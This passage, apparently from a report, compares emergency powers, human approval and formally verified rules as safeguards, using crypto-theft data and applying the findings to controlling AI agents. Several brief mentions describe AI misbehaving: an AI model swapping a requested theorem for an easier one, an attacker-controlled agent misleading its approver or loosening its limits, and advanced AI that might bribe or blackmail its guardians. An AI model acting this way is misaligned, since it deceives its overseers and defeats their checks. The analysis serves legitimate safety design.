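Votes are the slowest method and have the highest score, 87.8%, but Elem and Talmon warn against reading that figure as a measure of how well votes stop attacks. The five votes include the decisions on The DAO and Sui, where something had already stopped the money from moving. Sui's score of 73% is the share of the stolen money that the validators had frozen before anyone voted. Votes seem to be good at returning money once it has stopped moving.

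The difference between key holders and councils is also hard to interpret, because there are only nine cases and services that can organise a council may be better run in other ways. The researchers call councils a "sweet spot", and they may be right, but a few more incidents could easily change these numbers.

They also compared narrow interventions, which affect one account or one function, with broad ones, which stop a whole service or network. Narrow ones saved slightly more on average (43.5% against 40.4%) and took a median of 90 minutes instead of 114. Shutting everything down therefore seems to add little safety. In December 2025 the Flow network repaired the damage from counterfeit tokens by restricting 1,060 accounts, fewer than one in 10,000, although its validators had first halted the whole network.

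The data make it difficult to say how much emergency powers save overall. Fewer than 50 attacks caused about 80% of the losses, so the value of a power depends mainly on a few very large thefts. People intervened in 22% of the 601 attacks, but these accounted for 78% of the money, probably because large thefts get a response and small ones do not. A simple comparison of losses with and without intervention would therefore make emergency powers look harmful.

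Some of the largest recoveries involved no power over the code. Euler, a lending service without an immediate override, lost $197 million in March 2023 and got it back by pressuring and negotiating with the attacker.

### Emergency powers over an AI agent

All of these rescues except Balancer's automatic pause depended on people deciding to block or reverse something the code had allowed. They are evidence against relying on fixed rules alone, but they provide less support for having a person approve each action, since nobody on Sui or at StakeWise reviewed ordinary transactions. People stepped in only after something had clearly gone wrong, when the right decision was fairly obvious.

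A company that runs its own AI agent avoids part of the trade-off. Blockchain users worry about pause powers because a stranger holds them, but a company that stops its own agent mostly inconveniences itself. It therefore has little reason to let its off switch expire, as Balancer did with version 5.

The power to loosen an agent's limits is more dangerous than the power to stop it, because an attacker who controls the agent would want to loosen them. The bill-paying firm could let anyone in the office stop payments at once, but require two people and a day's wait to raise the $1,000 daily cap. A faster route for urgent requests would need at least as much protection, since an agent can describe any request as urgent. The firm would sometimes pay an important bill late as a result. Compound's unanimous vote suggests that the day's wait would achieve little unless at least one of the two people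 read the request.

An off switch cannot stop damage that is done in seconds. Key holders typically needed half an hour to contain an attack, and an agent can delete a customer database much faster than that. A company can restore the database if it keeps a backup the agent cannot reach. A backup cannot reverse a payment made through a smart contract, so the limit on payments has to be right before the agent makes one.

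## Loss data: contract flaws and failed human approvals

Several firms publish totals of stolen cryptocurrency by cause, which help to compare losses through flawed code with losses through the people who hold the keys. In the first half of 2026, most attacks exploited flaws in contracts, but most of the money was stolen in a few thefts that exploited keys, settings or company systems. The ranking of causes by money stolen depends on a few very large thefts and on how the firms classify them.

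### How the firms sort thefts

Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell tools for tracing cryptocurrency, Blockaid sells software that screens transactions, and Immunefi runs a marketplace where projects pay hackers to report flaws. All four gain customers when people worry about theft. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*, for example, recommends the company's own monitoring products by name. Immunefi's findings partly go against its interest. It earns most of its money from flaws in code, but The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* reports that Immunefi found the worst damage increasingly comes from stolen keys, configuration errors and weak control over privileged access.

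A comparison of coded rules with human approval would ideally separate losses from contract flaws, manipulated prices, stolen keys and deceived signers, but the firms use broader categories. According to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*, TRM's "infrastructure attacks" include stolen keys, compromised signers of multisignature wallets, and hijacked websites or suppliers. The category therefore combines thefts that may never have faced a human approver with thefts in which an approver was deceived. Price manipulation is also hard to isolate. The closest figure is Immunefi's for attacks using flash loans, which can finance price manipulation. These attacks were a dominant technique in 2020 and now cause a fraction of a percent of losses.

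The firms also count different victims. For 2025, Chainalysis reported $3.41 billion stolen by early December, TRM $2.7 billion for the year, and Blockaid, quoted by LCX, $2.58 billion. Thefts from personal wallets probably explain most of the gap. Catenaa (2025) reports that Chainalysis's total includes $713 million taken from individuals, and subtracting this leaves $2.70 billion.

### Bybit and the total for 2025

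On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, confirmed that the money came from an offline wallet (McGrath, 2025, *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history*). Several authorised people had to sign before money could leave this wallet, and they signed a transfer that differed from the one on their screens. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* traces the theft to a compromised signing interface, the software that shows signers what they are about to approve.

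The wallet's code followed its rule and acted once enough key holders had signed. The rule did not require the signers to have seen the real transaction, and a program on the blockchain cannot check what is on someone's screen.

Bybit accounted for 44% of Chainalysis's total for 2025. Without it, the total would have been $1.91 billion, 43% below the 2024 total of $3.38 billion instead of slightly above it. The share taken from individuals would have been 37% instead of 21%.

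Excluding the Bybit theft changes the comparison between code and people even more. Batycka's *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits* reports TRM's early figures for the first half of 2025, when $2.1 billion was stolen, over 80% of it through infrastructure attacks. If the share was exactly 80%, these attacks took $1.68 billion. Subtracting the $1.5 billion Bybit theft leaves $0.18 billion out of $0.6 billion, or 30%. If the share was 85%, the result would be 48%. So this one theft may determine whether attacks on keys, signers and company systems caused more than half of the losses in that period.

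Fortune (2025) attributes more than two-thirds of the money stolen in 2025 to three hacks. This is true only of losses from services such as exchanges, 69% of which Catenaa attributes to those hacks. The three hacks account for about 55% of the total if it includes individuals' losses.

### Drift and KelpDAO

TRM counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, more than in any earlier half-year, with losses of $972 million. Of these hacks, 125 were contract exploits. Infrastructure attacks were about 15% of the hacks but caused 76% of the losses, which works out to roughly 31 attacks averaging $24 million each. The contract exploits averaged at most $1.7 million. The median loss across all hacks was $219,000.

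Two thefts in April, which TRM attributes to North Korea, account for most of the infrastructure losses. Drift, a trading service, lost about $285 million, and KelpDAO, a service that issues tokens for deposited ether, lost about $292 million. Blockaid traced both thefts to operational failures rather than contract bugs, according to The Defiant, but the failures seem to have been different.

Drift's failure apparently involved its keys or the people who held them. Drift runs on the Solana blockchain, and Blockaid attributes more than 98% of Solana's losses in that half-year to compromised keys. That category doesn't show whether someone copied the keys or tricked their holders into signing.

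KelpDAO's loss seems to have come from the verification settings of a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. A bridge locks or destroys tokens on one blockchain and releases tokens on another after receiving a message that the first step has happened. The settings determine whose messages the bridge accepts, and if they are too lax, a false message can release money. Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026) lists failures of bridge verification among the year's main causes of loss, and Immunefi lists configuration errors between blockchains. If this is what happened, no person approved the release, and software applied a setting that someone had chosen in advance. That would make the theft more like MakerDAO's missing minimum bid than like Bybit.

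The infrastructure share of losses depends heavily on how thefts are classified. Counting KelpDAO alone as a failure of coded rules would reduce it from 76% to 46%. Excluding both April thefts would reduce it to 41%, or to 43% using the Blockaid figures that Unchained reports.

### Binance

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of it left in about twenty minutes, according to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026). The FBI attributed this theft to North Korea as well. Binance said in its first notice, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key. The attacker had got into its systems and submitted withdrawals, and Binance's own software signed them.

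There was apparently no human approver to deceive at that point. Exchanges keep some of their money in "hot wallets", which are connected to the internet and pay customers without waiting for a person. An automatic service signed what appeared to be authorised requests from inside the company. The theft was therefore a failure of access control, and it provides little direct evidence about either smart contracts or human review.

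A cap on automatic payments would have helped only if it had covered everything the key could sign. For example, the signing service could have stopped and called a person after paying out $200 million in an hour, about 3% of what the thieves took. But part of the attack used an Ethereum feature that lets a wallet's owner hand some control of it to a program. Signing that authorisation isn't a payment, so a cap that counted only payments would have missed it. Donnelly estimates that about $2.5 billion left one wallet this way in a single transaction. A cap would also have delayed honest customers on a busy day.

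After the theft, people who could freeze some of the assets limited the damage. Markovic (2026) reports in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* that the currency issuers Tether and Circle, along with other partners, helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day. According to Donnelly, another $3.33 billion is in assets that nobody can freeze.

AI also played a part in the theft, though people disagree about how large. Binance's incident report, as Markovic summarises it, describes a series of intrusions. In June an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered program. In September a fake employer persuaded a second engineer to run malicious code during a job interview. On October 20 the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' machines, one of which held a pass for installing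 software on company systems.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees for "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software from plain-language instructions. Ori Segal, who runs a cybersecurity company, takes a narrower view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the hijacked tool was the only new part of the attack and, of the other steps, that "none of it required a model". Segal sells a product for detecting suspicious video calls, so he benefits from attention to fake interviews, but his reading fits the published sequence better. The search for a coding tool explains the June download, while the later steps relied on a false employer, stolen passwords and a permission that was too broad. It is unclear how much harder it would have been for the attackers to reach the last two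 computers without the AI tool.

### The total for 2026

No complete total for 2026 exists yet, but losses come to at least $7.70 billion. That sum combines TRM's figure of $972 million for the first half, the $387 million that the exchange Bitget lost in September and the $6.34 billion from Binance. Binance accounts for 82% of it, and the minimum without Binance is $1.36 billion. Smaller thefts since June would raise both totals and slightly reduce Binance's share.

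Donnelly says that Bitget lost its money "the same way" as Binance, so both belong in TRM's infrastructure attack category. The table shows how that category's share changes as the largest thefts are removed.

| Thefts included | Total | Infrastructure share |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026, plus Bitget and Binance | $7.70 billion | 97% |
| The same without Binance | $1.36 billion | 83% |
| Also without Bitget, Drift and KelpDAO | $0.40 billion | 41% |

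The first row best shows where the money went, but the last may be more useful to a small company that no state is likely to target. In that row, keys, signers and company systems account for less than half the losses.

Losses in this field are normally concentrated in a few large thefts. Such thefts also dominated Elem and Talmon's data, and Global Ledger, another tracing firm, attributes nearly two-thirds of its total for the first half of 2026 to three hacks. Because so few events largely determine the totals, next year's ranking could easily be different.

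### What the totals cannot show

The totals don't show how much money each method was protecting, and comparing the methods' risk requires dividing losses by that amount. Suppose human approvals protect $500 billion and $1.5 billion of it is lost in a year, while contracts protect $50 billion and $300 million of it is lost. Losses under human approval would be five times as large, but the loss rate would be 0.3%, half the 0.6% rate for contracts.

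The share of money lost to flaws in real contracts can be roughly estimated. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) puts what appears to be the whole of DeFi at $130 billion. TRM's figures imply that contract exploits took at most $209 million in the first half of the year, or about 0.16% of that total. But many of the same services also depend on keys and settings, as Drift and KelpDAO did, so the $130 billion was exposed to both kinds of failure. There is no comparable figure for money that only human approval protects.

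For very large sums, the worst single mistake matters more than the error rate. The Binance wallet that lost the most had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions. Almost all the payments it signed automatically were legitimate, but it still lost billions within minutes. A human approver could have a similar record.

Attackers also choose the easier target, so if developers make contracts harder to exploit, thieves will turn to the people who hold the keys. Losses through keys may then rise even though nobody has become more careless. Immunefi describes a shift of this kind. Chainalysis likewise found that DeFi hacks stayed "suppressed" in 2025 while attacks on keys grew, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). Heavy losses through keys may therefore partly reflect better contracts, and they don't show how contracts would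 do if thieves could no longer get at the keys.

Many thefts have several causes, but a classification lists each theft under only one. At Binance, a better virus scanner, a narrower permission or a limit on what the signing service would sign could each have prevented or reduced the loss. At Beanstalk, a badly designed voting rule let an attacker obtain a genuine approval, so both the code and the approval failed.

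Prevented losses mostly go unrecorded. Yearly reports rarely include the suspicious transfers that finance officers refuse or the invalid withdrawals that contracts reject, so nobody knows how often careful signers have stopped a theft like the one at Bybit.

Totals can also obscure small losses. Fortune reports that Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, which makes the average loss about $4,500. TRM's totals for hacks leave out phishing and fraud, which often work by persuading the victim to approve something. Counting every theft equally would make individuals who hold their own keys look far less safe than contracts. But individuals usually have no colleague to check their decisions, so their losses are weak evidence about a company's approval process.

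### Has AI increased attacks on old contracts?

Hacks rose sharply in the months after the Truebit attack, which one security specialist suspected was automated with AI. TRM counted 83 in the first half of 2025 and 207 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 150%. Blockaid's count rose faster, from 63 in all of 2025 to 212 in the first half of 2026, nearly seven times the previous monthly rate.

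These two increases are too different to be measures of the same thing. Blockaid counted fewer hacks in all of 2025 than TRM counted in six months of that year, so Blockaid must have used a stricter threshold or missed some.

*Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, gave that rate at the Oxford Union in November and linked it to AI helping attackers. That would mean between 540 and 725 hacks in six months, about three times what the firms recorded for the first half of the year. Attacks may have become more frequent since June, or Zhao may have included smaller ones. Binance had also just lost $6.3 billion, which gave Zhao a reason to present hacking as a problem for the whole industry.

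TRM offers a simpler explanation for the rise. Attackers have more to exploit as the number of DeFi services, tokens and contracts grows, and there are already thousands. TRM doesn't say whether the number of targets also grew by 150%. If it grew much less, something else must have contributed. TRM told Bloomberg that the April attackers appeared to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. But Drift and KelpDAO were large thefts through keys and settings, so they aren't evidence about old contracts.

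Total losses fell from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, by TRM's revised count, to $972 million in the first half of 2026. Without the Bybit theft, the 2025 figure was $840 million and losses rose by about 16%, so the fall in the total isn't evidence against AI's influence.

AI has probably made at least some of these attacks easier, since experiments show that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in contracts. But the published counts can't show how much of the increase it caused. TRM doesn't sort its 125 contract exploits by contract age. To test the claim, researchers would need to know how many old contracts still hold money and whether thieves attack a larger proportion of them than before.

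### Approval without reliable information

The Bybit theft seriously weakens the case for simply preferring human approval to coded rules. The exchange kept its keys offline and required several people to sign, but it still lost at least seven times as much in one theft as was lost in all 125 contract exploits in the first half of 2026 combined. More signers who relied on the same interface would not have helped much.

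But the Bybit signers didn't have accurate information about what they were approving, and a coded rule can fail for the same reason. MakerDAO's software relied on late prices, and KelpDAO's bridge apparently accepted a false message. The Bybit case shows that approval based on false information gives little protection, but the loss data contain hardly any evidence of how often signers with accurate information approve a bad transfer.

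A person who approves an AI agent's payments from the agent's own summary is in much the same position as Bybit's signers. If the agent is mistaken or an attacker controls it, the summary may describe a $90 payment to the stationer when the actual request is for something else. The bill-paying firm could have its bank's software show the payee and amount on a separate device, so that a false summary alone would not deceive the approver.

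Binance's loss, if anything, supports adding human approval. A person who saw $2.5 billion about to leave one wallet would probably have asked why. But nobody could review all 18.9 million of that wallet's payments, so software would have to select the few that a person should see. Its rule would need to cover transfers of control as well as large payments.

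## Formal verification: what proofs about code have guaranteed

Developers usually look for flaws in a contract by testing it, which covers only the cases they think to try. Formal verification can cover every case, because it uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that would work for all programs, but developers can still prove properties of particular programs.

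Engineers have formally verified compilers, an operating system kernel, cryptographic code and some smart contracts. Later testing found bugs in several verified systems, mostly in places the proofs didn't cover.

### From a program to a checked proof

Take a contract that issues a token and records how many each account holds. Verifying it involves five things.

1. Developers write the program. Here, a transfer function checks that the sender has enough tokens, subtracts the amount from the sender's balance and adds it to the recipient's.
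2. They write a specification. For a token, it could require that all the balances always add up to the total supply.
3. A person or a piece of software constructs a proof, a series of logical steps showing that the program meets the specification.
4. A checker, which is itself a program, examines every step and rejects the proof if one of them doesn't follow.
5. Anyone who relies on the result also relies on a trusted base: the hardware, compilers and other parts that the proof assumes to be correct without proving it.

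The checker examines every proof, no matter who wrote it. This makes the checker an important part of the trusted base, so the designers of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, kept theirs small. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported an error that could let a false proof through the core of the checker in any release of Lean 3, the previous version. Other tools, such as Dafny, find most of the logical steps automatically, which saves a lot of work, but their users have to trust a larger and more complicated piece of software.

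### A token whose balances always add up

Suppose Ana has 60 tokens, Ben has 30 and a shop run by a smart contract has 10, for a total supply of 100. If Ana sends Ben 20, she has 40, he has 50, the shop still has 10, and the total is still 100.

A proof has to show this for every possible transfer. Let b(x) be the balance of account x before a transfer, b′(x) its balance afterwards, and S the total supply. The invariant is

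Σ b(x) = S.

A transfer of n tokens from account f to a different account t changes only two balances, to b′(f) = b(f) − n and b′(t) = b(t) + n. The new total is therefore

Σ b′(x) = Σ b(x) − n + n = S.

This leaves the case where someone sends tokens to their own account. Suppose Ana has 60 tokens and sends herself 20. If the code looks up both balances before changing either, it calculates 40 for the sender and 80 for the recipient. It then writes 40 and then 80 to her account, so she ends up with 80. A tester could easily overlook this case, but the checker rejects any proof that omits it. The developer has to correct the code so that it reads the balance again after the subtraction.

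The other functions, such as those that create or destroy tokens, need their own proofs. If the invariant is true when the contract starts and no function can break it, it stays true after any number of calls in any order.

Suppose the tokens are worth $50 each, but whoever set up the shop mistyped the price, and Ben buys all 10 for $1 in total. Ben now has 40 tokens, the shop has none and Ana still has 60, so the total is 100. The shop has lost $499, but the invariant holds. It would also hold if a thief used Ana's stolen key to take all 60 of her tokens, or if the transfer function did nothing.

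More rules can narrow the gap. The rule "Only an account's owner may reduce its balance" would stop some thefts, but not one committed with a stolen key. The rule "Every sale must bring in at least $50 per token" would have stopped Ben's purchase, but if the market price rises to $80, it will still allow sales at $50. To follow the market, the contract needs an oracle, and the proof then has to assume that the oracle's price is right.

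### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in a study of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and follows a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly.

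| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code around the verified part | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A server that carried out a request twice could still pass |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, which did not behave as the verified part needed it to. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang. In one of these, code that came directly from verified source ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover memory limits.

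The bugs in the tools and specifications hadn't yet caused a server to fail, but they weakened the guarantee. One tool stopped reading the verifier's report before the line showing that the prover had crashed, so after a crash it would approve any program, even one that contained a false assertion.

To test IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of the program to disable the code that ignores duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because they hadn't intended to guarantee protection against duplicates. A payment system with the same gap could pay an invoice twice.

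The zero in the table is the best evidence in favour of verification. The study took more than eight months, and the researchers specifically looked for protocol bugs. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features and users. But verification does add protection, because a verified part can go wrong only if the code contains a mistake and another mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it.

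### Beyond the edge of the proof

CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, has a similar record. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, describes a CompCert problem from 2011. The compiler put the number −44,432 in part of an instruction that can't hold anything below −32,768. CompCert's proof depended on its developers' assumption that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would catch numbers that didn't fit, but the assembler didn't catch them.

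Sometimes developers prove only part of a system and users assume that the proof covers all of it. Cryspen's libcrux is a library of cryptographic code with formal proofs. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that one of its components produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. On certain processors, one function had passed the wrong values to another. Buterin cites an analysis by Nadim Kobeissi, who found that the first function belonged to a section whose proof was unfinished. Kobeissi's list of ways verification can fail also includes wrong specifications and false assumptions that the proof system accepts without warning.

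A more recent example is lean-zip. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI produced it by translating the widely used compression library zlib into Lean, then proved the code correct "for every possible input". But a bug turned up in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had verified. The parser reads how a file is organised before unpacking it, and leaving it unverified is risky because it handles files from strangers. Another bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so a proof about lean-zip assumes that it works correctly.

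### Verified smart contracts

*Formal verification of smart contracts*, an ethereum.org guide, recommends formal verification as one of several techniques for contract security. MakerDAO used it early. In *Formally verified EVM golf and reverse bug bounties*, presented at a 2019 developers' conference, Livnev and Lundfall demonstrated the tools that had verified the core contracts of MakerDAO's multi-collateral system. They worked from a precise mathematical description of how Ethereum executes programs, which let them specify a contract's complete behaviour and prove that the code matched it.

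The same system's auctions gave away ether in March 2020. Its code seems to have worked correctly, since its designers intended it to sell to the highest bidder when time ran out. A proof that the auctions followed this rule would have been valid, but it would not have shown that the highest bid might be zero.

A correct contract can also act on false information, as KelpDAO's did in April 2026. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) explains that the bridge contract accepted messages with the approval of a single outside signer, which an attacker compromised. The contract then released 116,500 tokens, as its design required. Runtime Verification, which sells formal modelling, recommends it as the solution. A proof about the contract alone would not have helped, but a model of the whole bridge, including the signer, might well have shown that one false message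 was enough to empty it.

### AI makes proofs much cheaper

Until recently, few companies could afford formal verification. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Its proof is 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code.

AI now writes much of the proof in formal verification. In one of the larger projects, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, worked with an AI assistant on a proof about the borrow checker for Move, a language for smart contracts. A reference records where a program keeps a piece of data. If the program overwrites that data, the reference may no longer point to anything valid, and an attacker might exploit this to take funds. The borrow checker inspects each contract before it runs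 and rejects any that could leave a reference invalid.

*Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) describes a new design for the checker and gives a proof in Lean that a program the checker accepts can never use an invalid reference. One proof therefore covers every contract that passes the check. The developers of the Sui blockchain have built the design into their software. The proof is about a version of the checker written in Lean, so the researchers also ran that version on the Move compiler's test programs to make sure its results matched the compiler's.

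The Lean development runs to about 39,000 lines. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the language, says the work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That is roughly 1,400 lines a day, about 30 times the rate for seL4. The estimate implies a speedup of only four or five times, which is probably the fairer figure because tools have improved since 2009 and the two proofs were very different. The AI repaired broken proofs and worked through routine cases. People still had to find new strategies, and the reasoning about function calls took two days.

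Other results suggest this was not a fluke. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team used AI to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in a few weeks, producing more than 100,000 lines of proof. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), two AI models working together wrote the specifications and hints that Dafny needed to verify 108 of 110 programs, taking two attempts on average.

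### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a proof that is easy to produce is only useful if it proves the right property. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Sergey, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts a list. A plausible specification might require the result to be in ascending order and to contain everything in the original list, but this allows extra items. Given an empty list, a program could return a list containing a zero and still satisfy the specification.

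Published specifications contain similar mistakes. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) reports defects in two collections of problems that researchers use to measure how well AI writes verified code. The defects affected 16 of the 189 entries in one collection and 18 of the 161 in the other, nearly 10% overall. In 28 of the 34 defective entries, the specification was so weak that it would have accepted wrong answers.

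Most of these defects were found without any proof. Software takes a sample input with a known correct answer, generates other answers at random, and checks whether the specification accepts any of them. If it does, the specification is probably too weak. This method found 13 of the defects in nine minutes on a laptop, whereas comparing specifications with an AI prover took about eight hours. But the method works only when each input has one right answer. A rule that no payment may exceed $100 is meant to allow payments of $90 or $50, or no payment, so the test would flag it as too weak even if it was exactly what the firm wanted.

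AI-written specifications may already be better than those in the benchmarks. The specifications written by Feng and colleagues' system departed from the intended meaning in 5 of 188 cases, and two of those were only stricter than necessary. The other three were wrong, but random testing missed the errors because the sample answers happened to satisfy the specifications.

The figures that developers quote for verified code can also mislead, because a program can pass verification with almost nothing proved about it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of problems, but nearly 95% of those contained no statement of what the result should be. Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The method's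 instructions didn't ask for such a statement, so this result is little evidence of what AI can or can't do.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested a stricter system of their own, in which every program had to refer to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires a non-negative result, a program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and pass.

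So a person still has to approve the specification. Buterin recalls that one AI model, asked to prove a statement, replaced it with an easier one. Anyone who had looked only at whether the checker accepted the proof would have missed this. Approving a specification once, with time to think, is a better use of a reviewer's time than approving forty bookings a day, but Sergey points out that reading formal statements fluently takes considerable training.

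### Where Buterin expects proofs to work

Buterin argues in his essay that verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the implementation. One of his examples is the STARK, a kind of cryptographic proof that a program produced a particular output. The software is extremely complicated, but its main goal fits in a sentence: if the software accepts a proof, the program produced that output, unless someone has broken the underlying cryptography.

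A proof can also show that a complicated program always gives the same result as a simpler one. Developers of the software that runs Ethereum contracts can write one version for speed and another for readability, then prove the two equivalent, so that people need to read only the second. Buterin concedes that even ten versions proven equivalent could share the same fatal flaw, but he considers this much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

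Several of the failed contracts fit this description. "No member may withdraw more than their share" is much simpler than The DAO's code. "Nobody can make a profit by buying tokens and selling them straight back" is simpler than Truebit's pricing formula, and trying to prove it would probably have exposed the overflow. Balancer's rule could have been that trades never leave a pool worth less to its depositors. Developers who tried to prove these rules would have had a good chance of finding the flaws.

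The goals of MakerDAO and Terra are easy to state in English but hard to state formally. "The collateral sells for a fair price" depends on who bids, and "TerraUSD stays at $1" depends on what millions of people believe about it. A proof could cover either goal only by assuming that enough buyers appear, an assumption that failed in both cases.

The principle also wouldn't have prevented the bugs in libcrux and CompCert, which both had clear goals and were good candidates for verification. Those bugs were in parts that the proofs didn't cover. Developers need ordinary testing for such parts, and Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

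Buterin expects software to divide into a small, secure core and a large, less reliable remainder. Developers would verify the core as fully as they can and run everything else in isolation with as few permissions as possible. The bill-paying firm's spending limit could be part of such a core. Its simplest version hardly needs a proof, because the code is about as short as the rule. Getting the code right is harder when five copies of the agent share one daily limit of $1,000. If two copies check the total at the same moment and both see $900, each may spend another $100, and the firm pays out $1,100. Tests may never produce that timing, but a proof has to account for every possible order of events.

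### "Spec is law": checking rules while the contract runs

Developers can also have the contract check after every transaction that its rules still hold. In a16z's *Big Ideas 2026* (2025), a collection of predictions from a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency companies, Daejun Park proposed making this standard practice. Park wants developers to prove the most important invariants of a whole system before release, with AI doing much of the work. They would also write those invariants into the contract, which would cancel any transaction that broke one, even if the rest of the code allowed it.

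A blockchain suits this approach unusually well because a contract can let a whole transaction run, check the result and undo everything if a rule was broken. Schneider's monitor had to allow or block each step without information about what would follow. A suitable check would stop even an attack as quick as the one on Truebit.

Park argues that "almost every exploit to date would have tripped one of these checks". The cases in the earlier sections support this claim for errors within a single contract, but much less for other errors.

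| Failure | A rule that could have stopped it | What the contract would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO | No member withdraws more than their share | Its own records |
| Truebit | Nobody profits from buying and selling straight back | Its own records |
| Balancer | Trades never reduce what a deposit is worth | Its own records |
| MakerDAO | No auction sells far below the market price | The current price |
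| KelpDAO | Tokens released here never exceed those locked elsewhere | Events on another blockchain |
| Terra | Redemptions stop when Luna can't cover them | What buyers would pay for Luna |

At MakerDAO, a check could have made things worse for a while. The oracle reported $166 for ether worth about $130. A rule against selling for less than 90% of the reported price would have set the minimum at about $149, so the contract would have refused every honest bid. A check in the KelpDAO contract would have had to rely on a message like the one the attacker forged. At Terra, stopping redemptions would probably have started a run itself.

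The claim also covers only contract exploits, which caused a minority of recent losses by value. For example, a check on Bybit's wallet would have found nothing wrong unless it limited transfer size.

The bugs in the first three rows look easier to catch in hindsight than they were. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company blog, says formal specification would have caught the Balancer bug "by definition". That is true only if somebody had written the right rule precisely before the attack. Contracts have to allow for some rounding, so suppose the rule let the pool lose up to one part in a million on each trade. An attacker who made 100,000 trades could then remove almost 10% of the pool without breaking the rule. Comparing the pool's value with its value at the start of the transaction would catch this if all the trades were in one transaction, but not if the attacker spread them over many.

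A fairer test would count how many attacks were stopped by rules that developers had written beforehand. The evidence may soon exist, because many services are already adopting such checks, according to DL News' *A16z Crypto wants DeFi to ditch ‘code is law’*. The test should also count the honest transactions that the checks blocked. A slightly too strict rule, such as one that doesn't allow for a cent of rounding in the interest, could make every withdrawal fail. If nobody could change the contract, the depositors' money would then be stuck for good, as it was in Parity's wallets.

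## Arguments for and against binding AI agents by proof

Developers can make a smart contract cancel any transaction that breaks a proved rule. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research propose that physical machines such as drones, computer chips and laboratory equipment should similarly refuse any potentially dangerous action that comes without a proof of its safety. They say this is the only way to build very powerful AI that people can be certain of controlling.

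### The argument in four steps

1. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.
2. Proofs can be very hard to find, but they are cheap to check. The checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, is only 300 lines of code, so people can understand the checker even if they can't follow the proof.
3. If no proof of a safety property exists, there is some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way.
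4. Machines that could do serious harm should therefore demand a proof before they act, and a trusted checker should examine it.

Binding an AI by proof doesn't require anyone to trust it. The AI may write both the program and the proof, as long as it doesn't write the checker. People are easier to influence than a checker, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail those who guard dangerous facilities. This is their main reason for not relying on a few human approvers.

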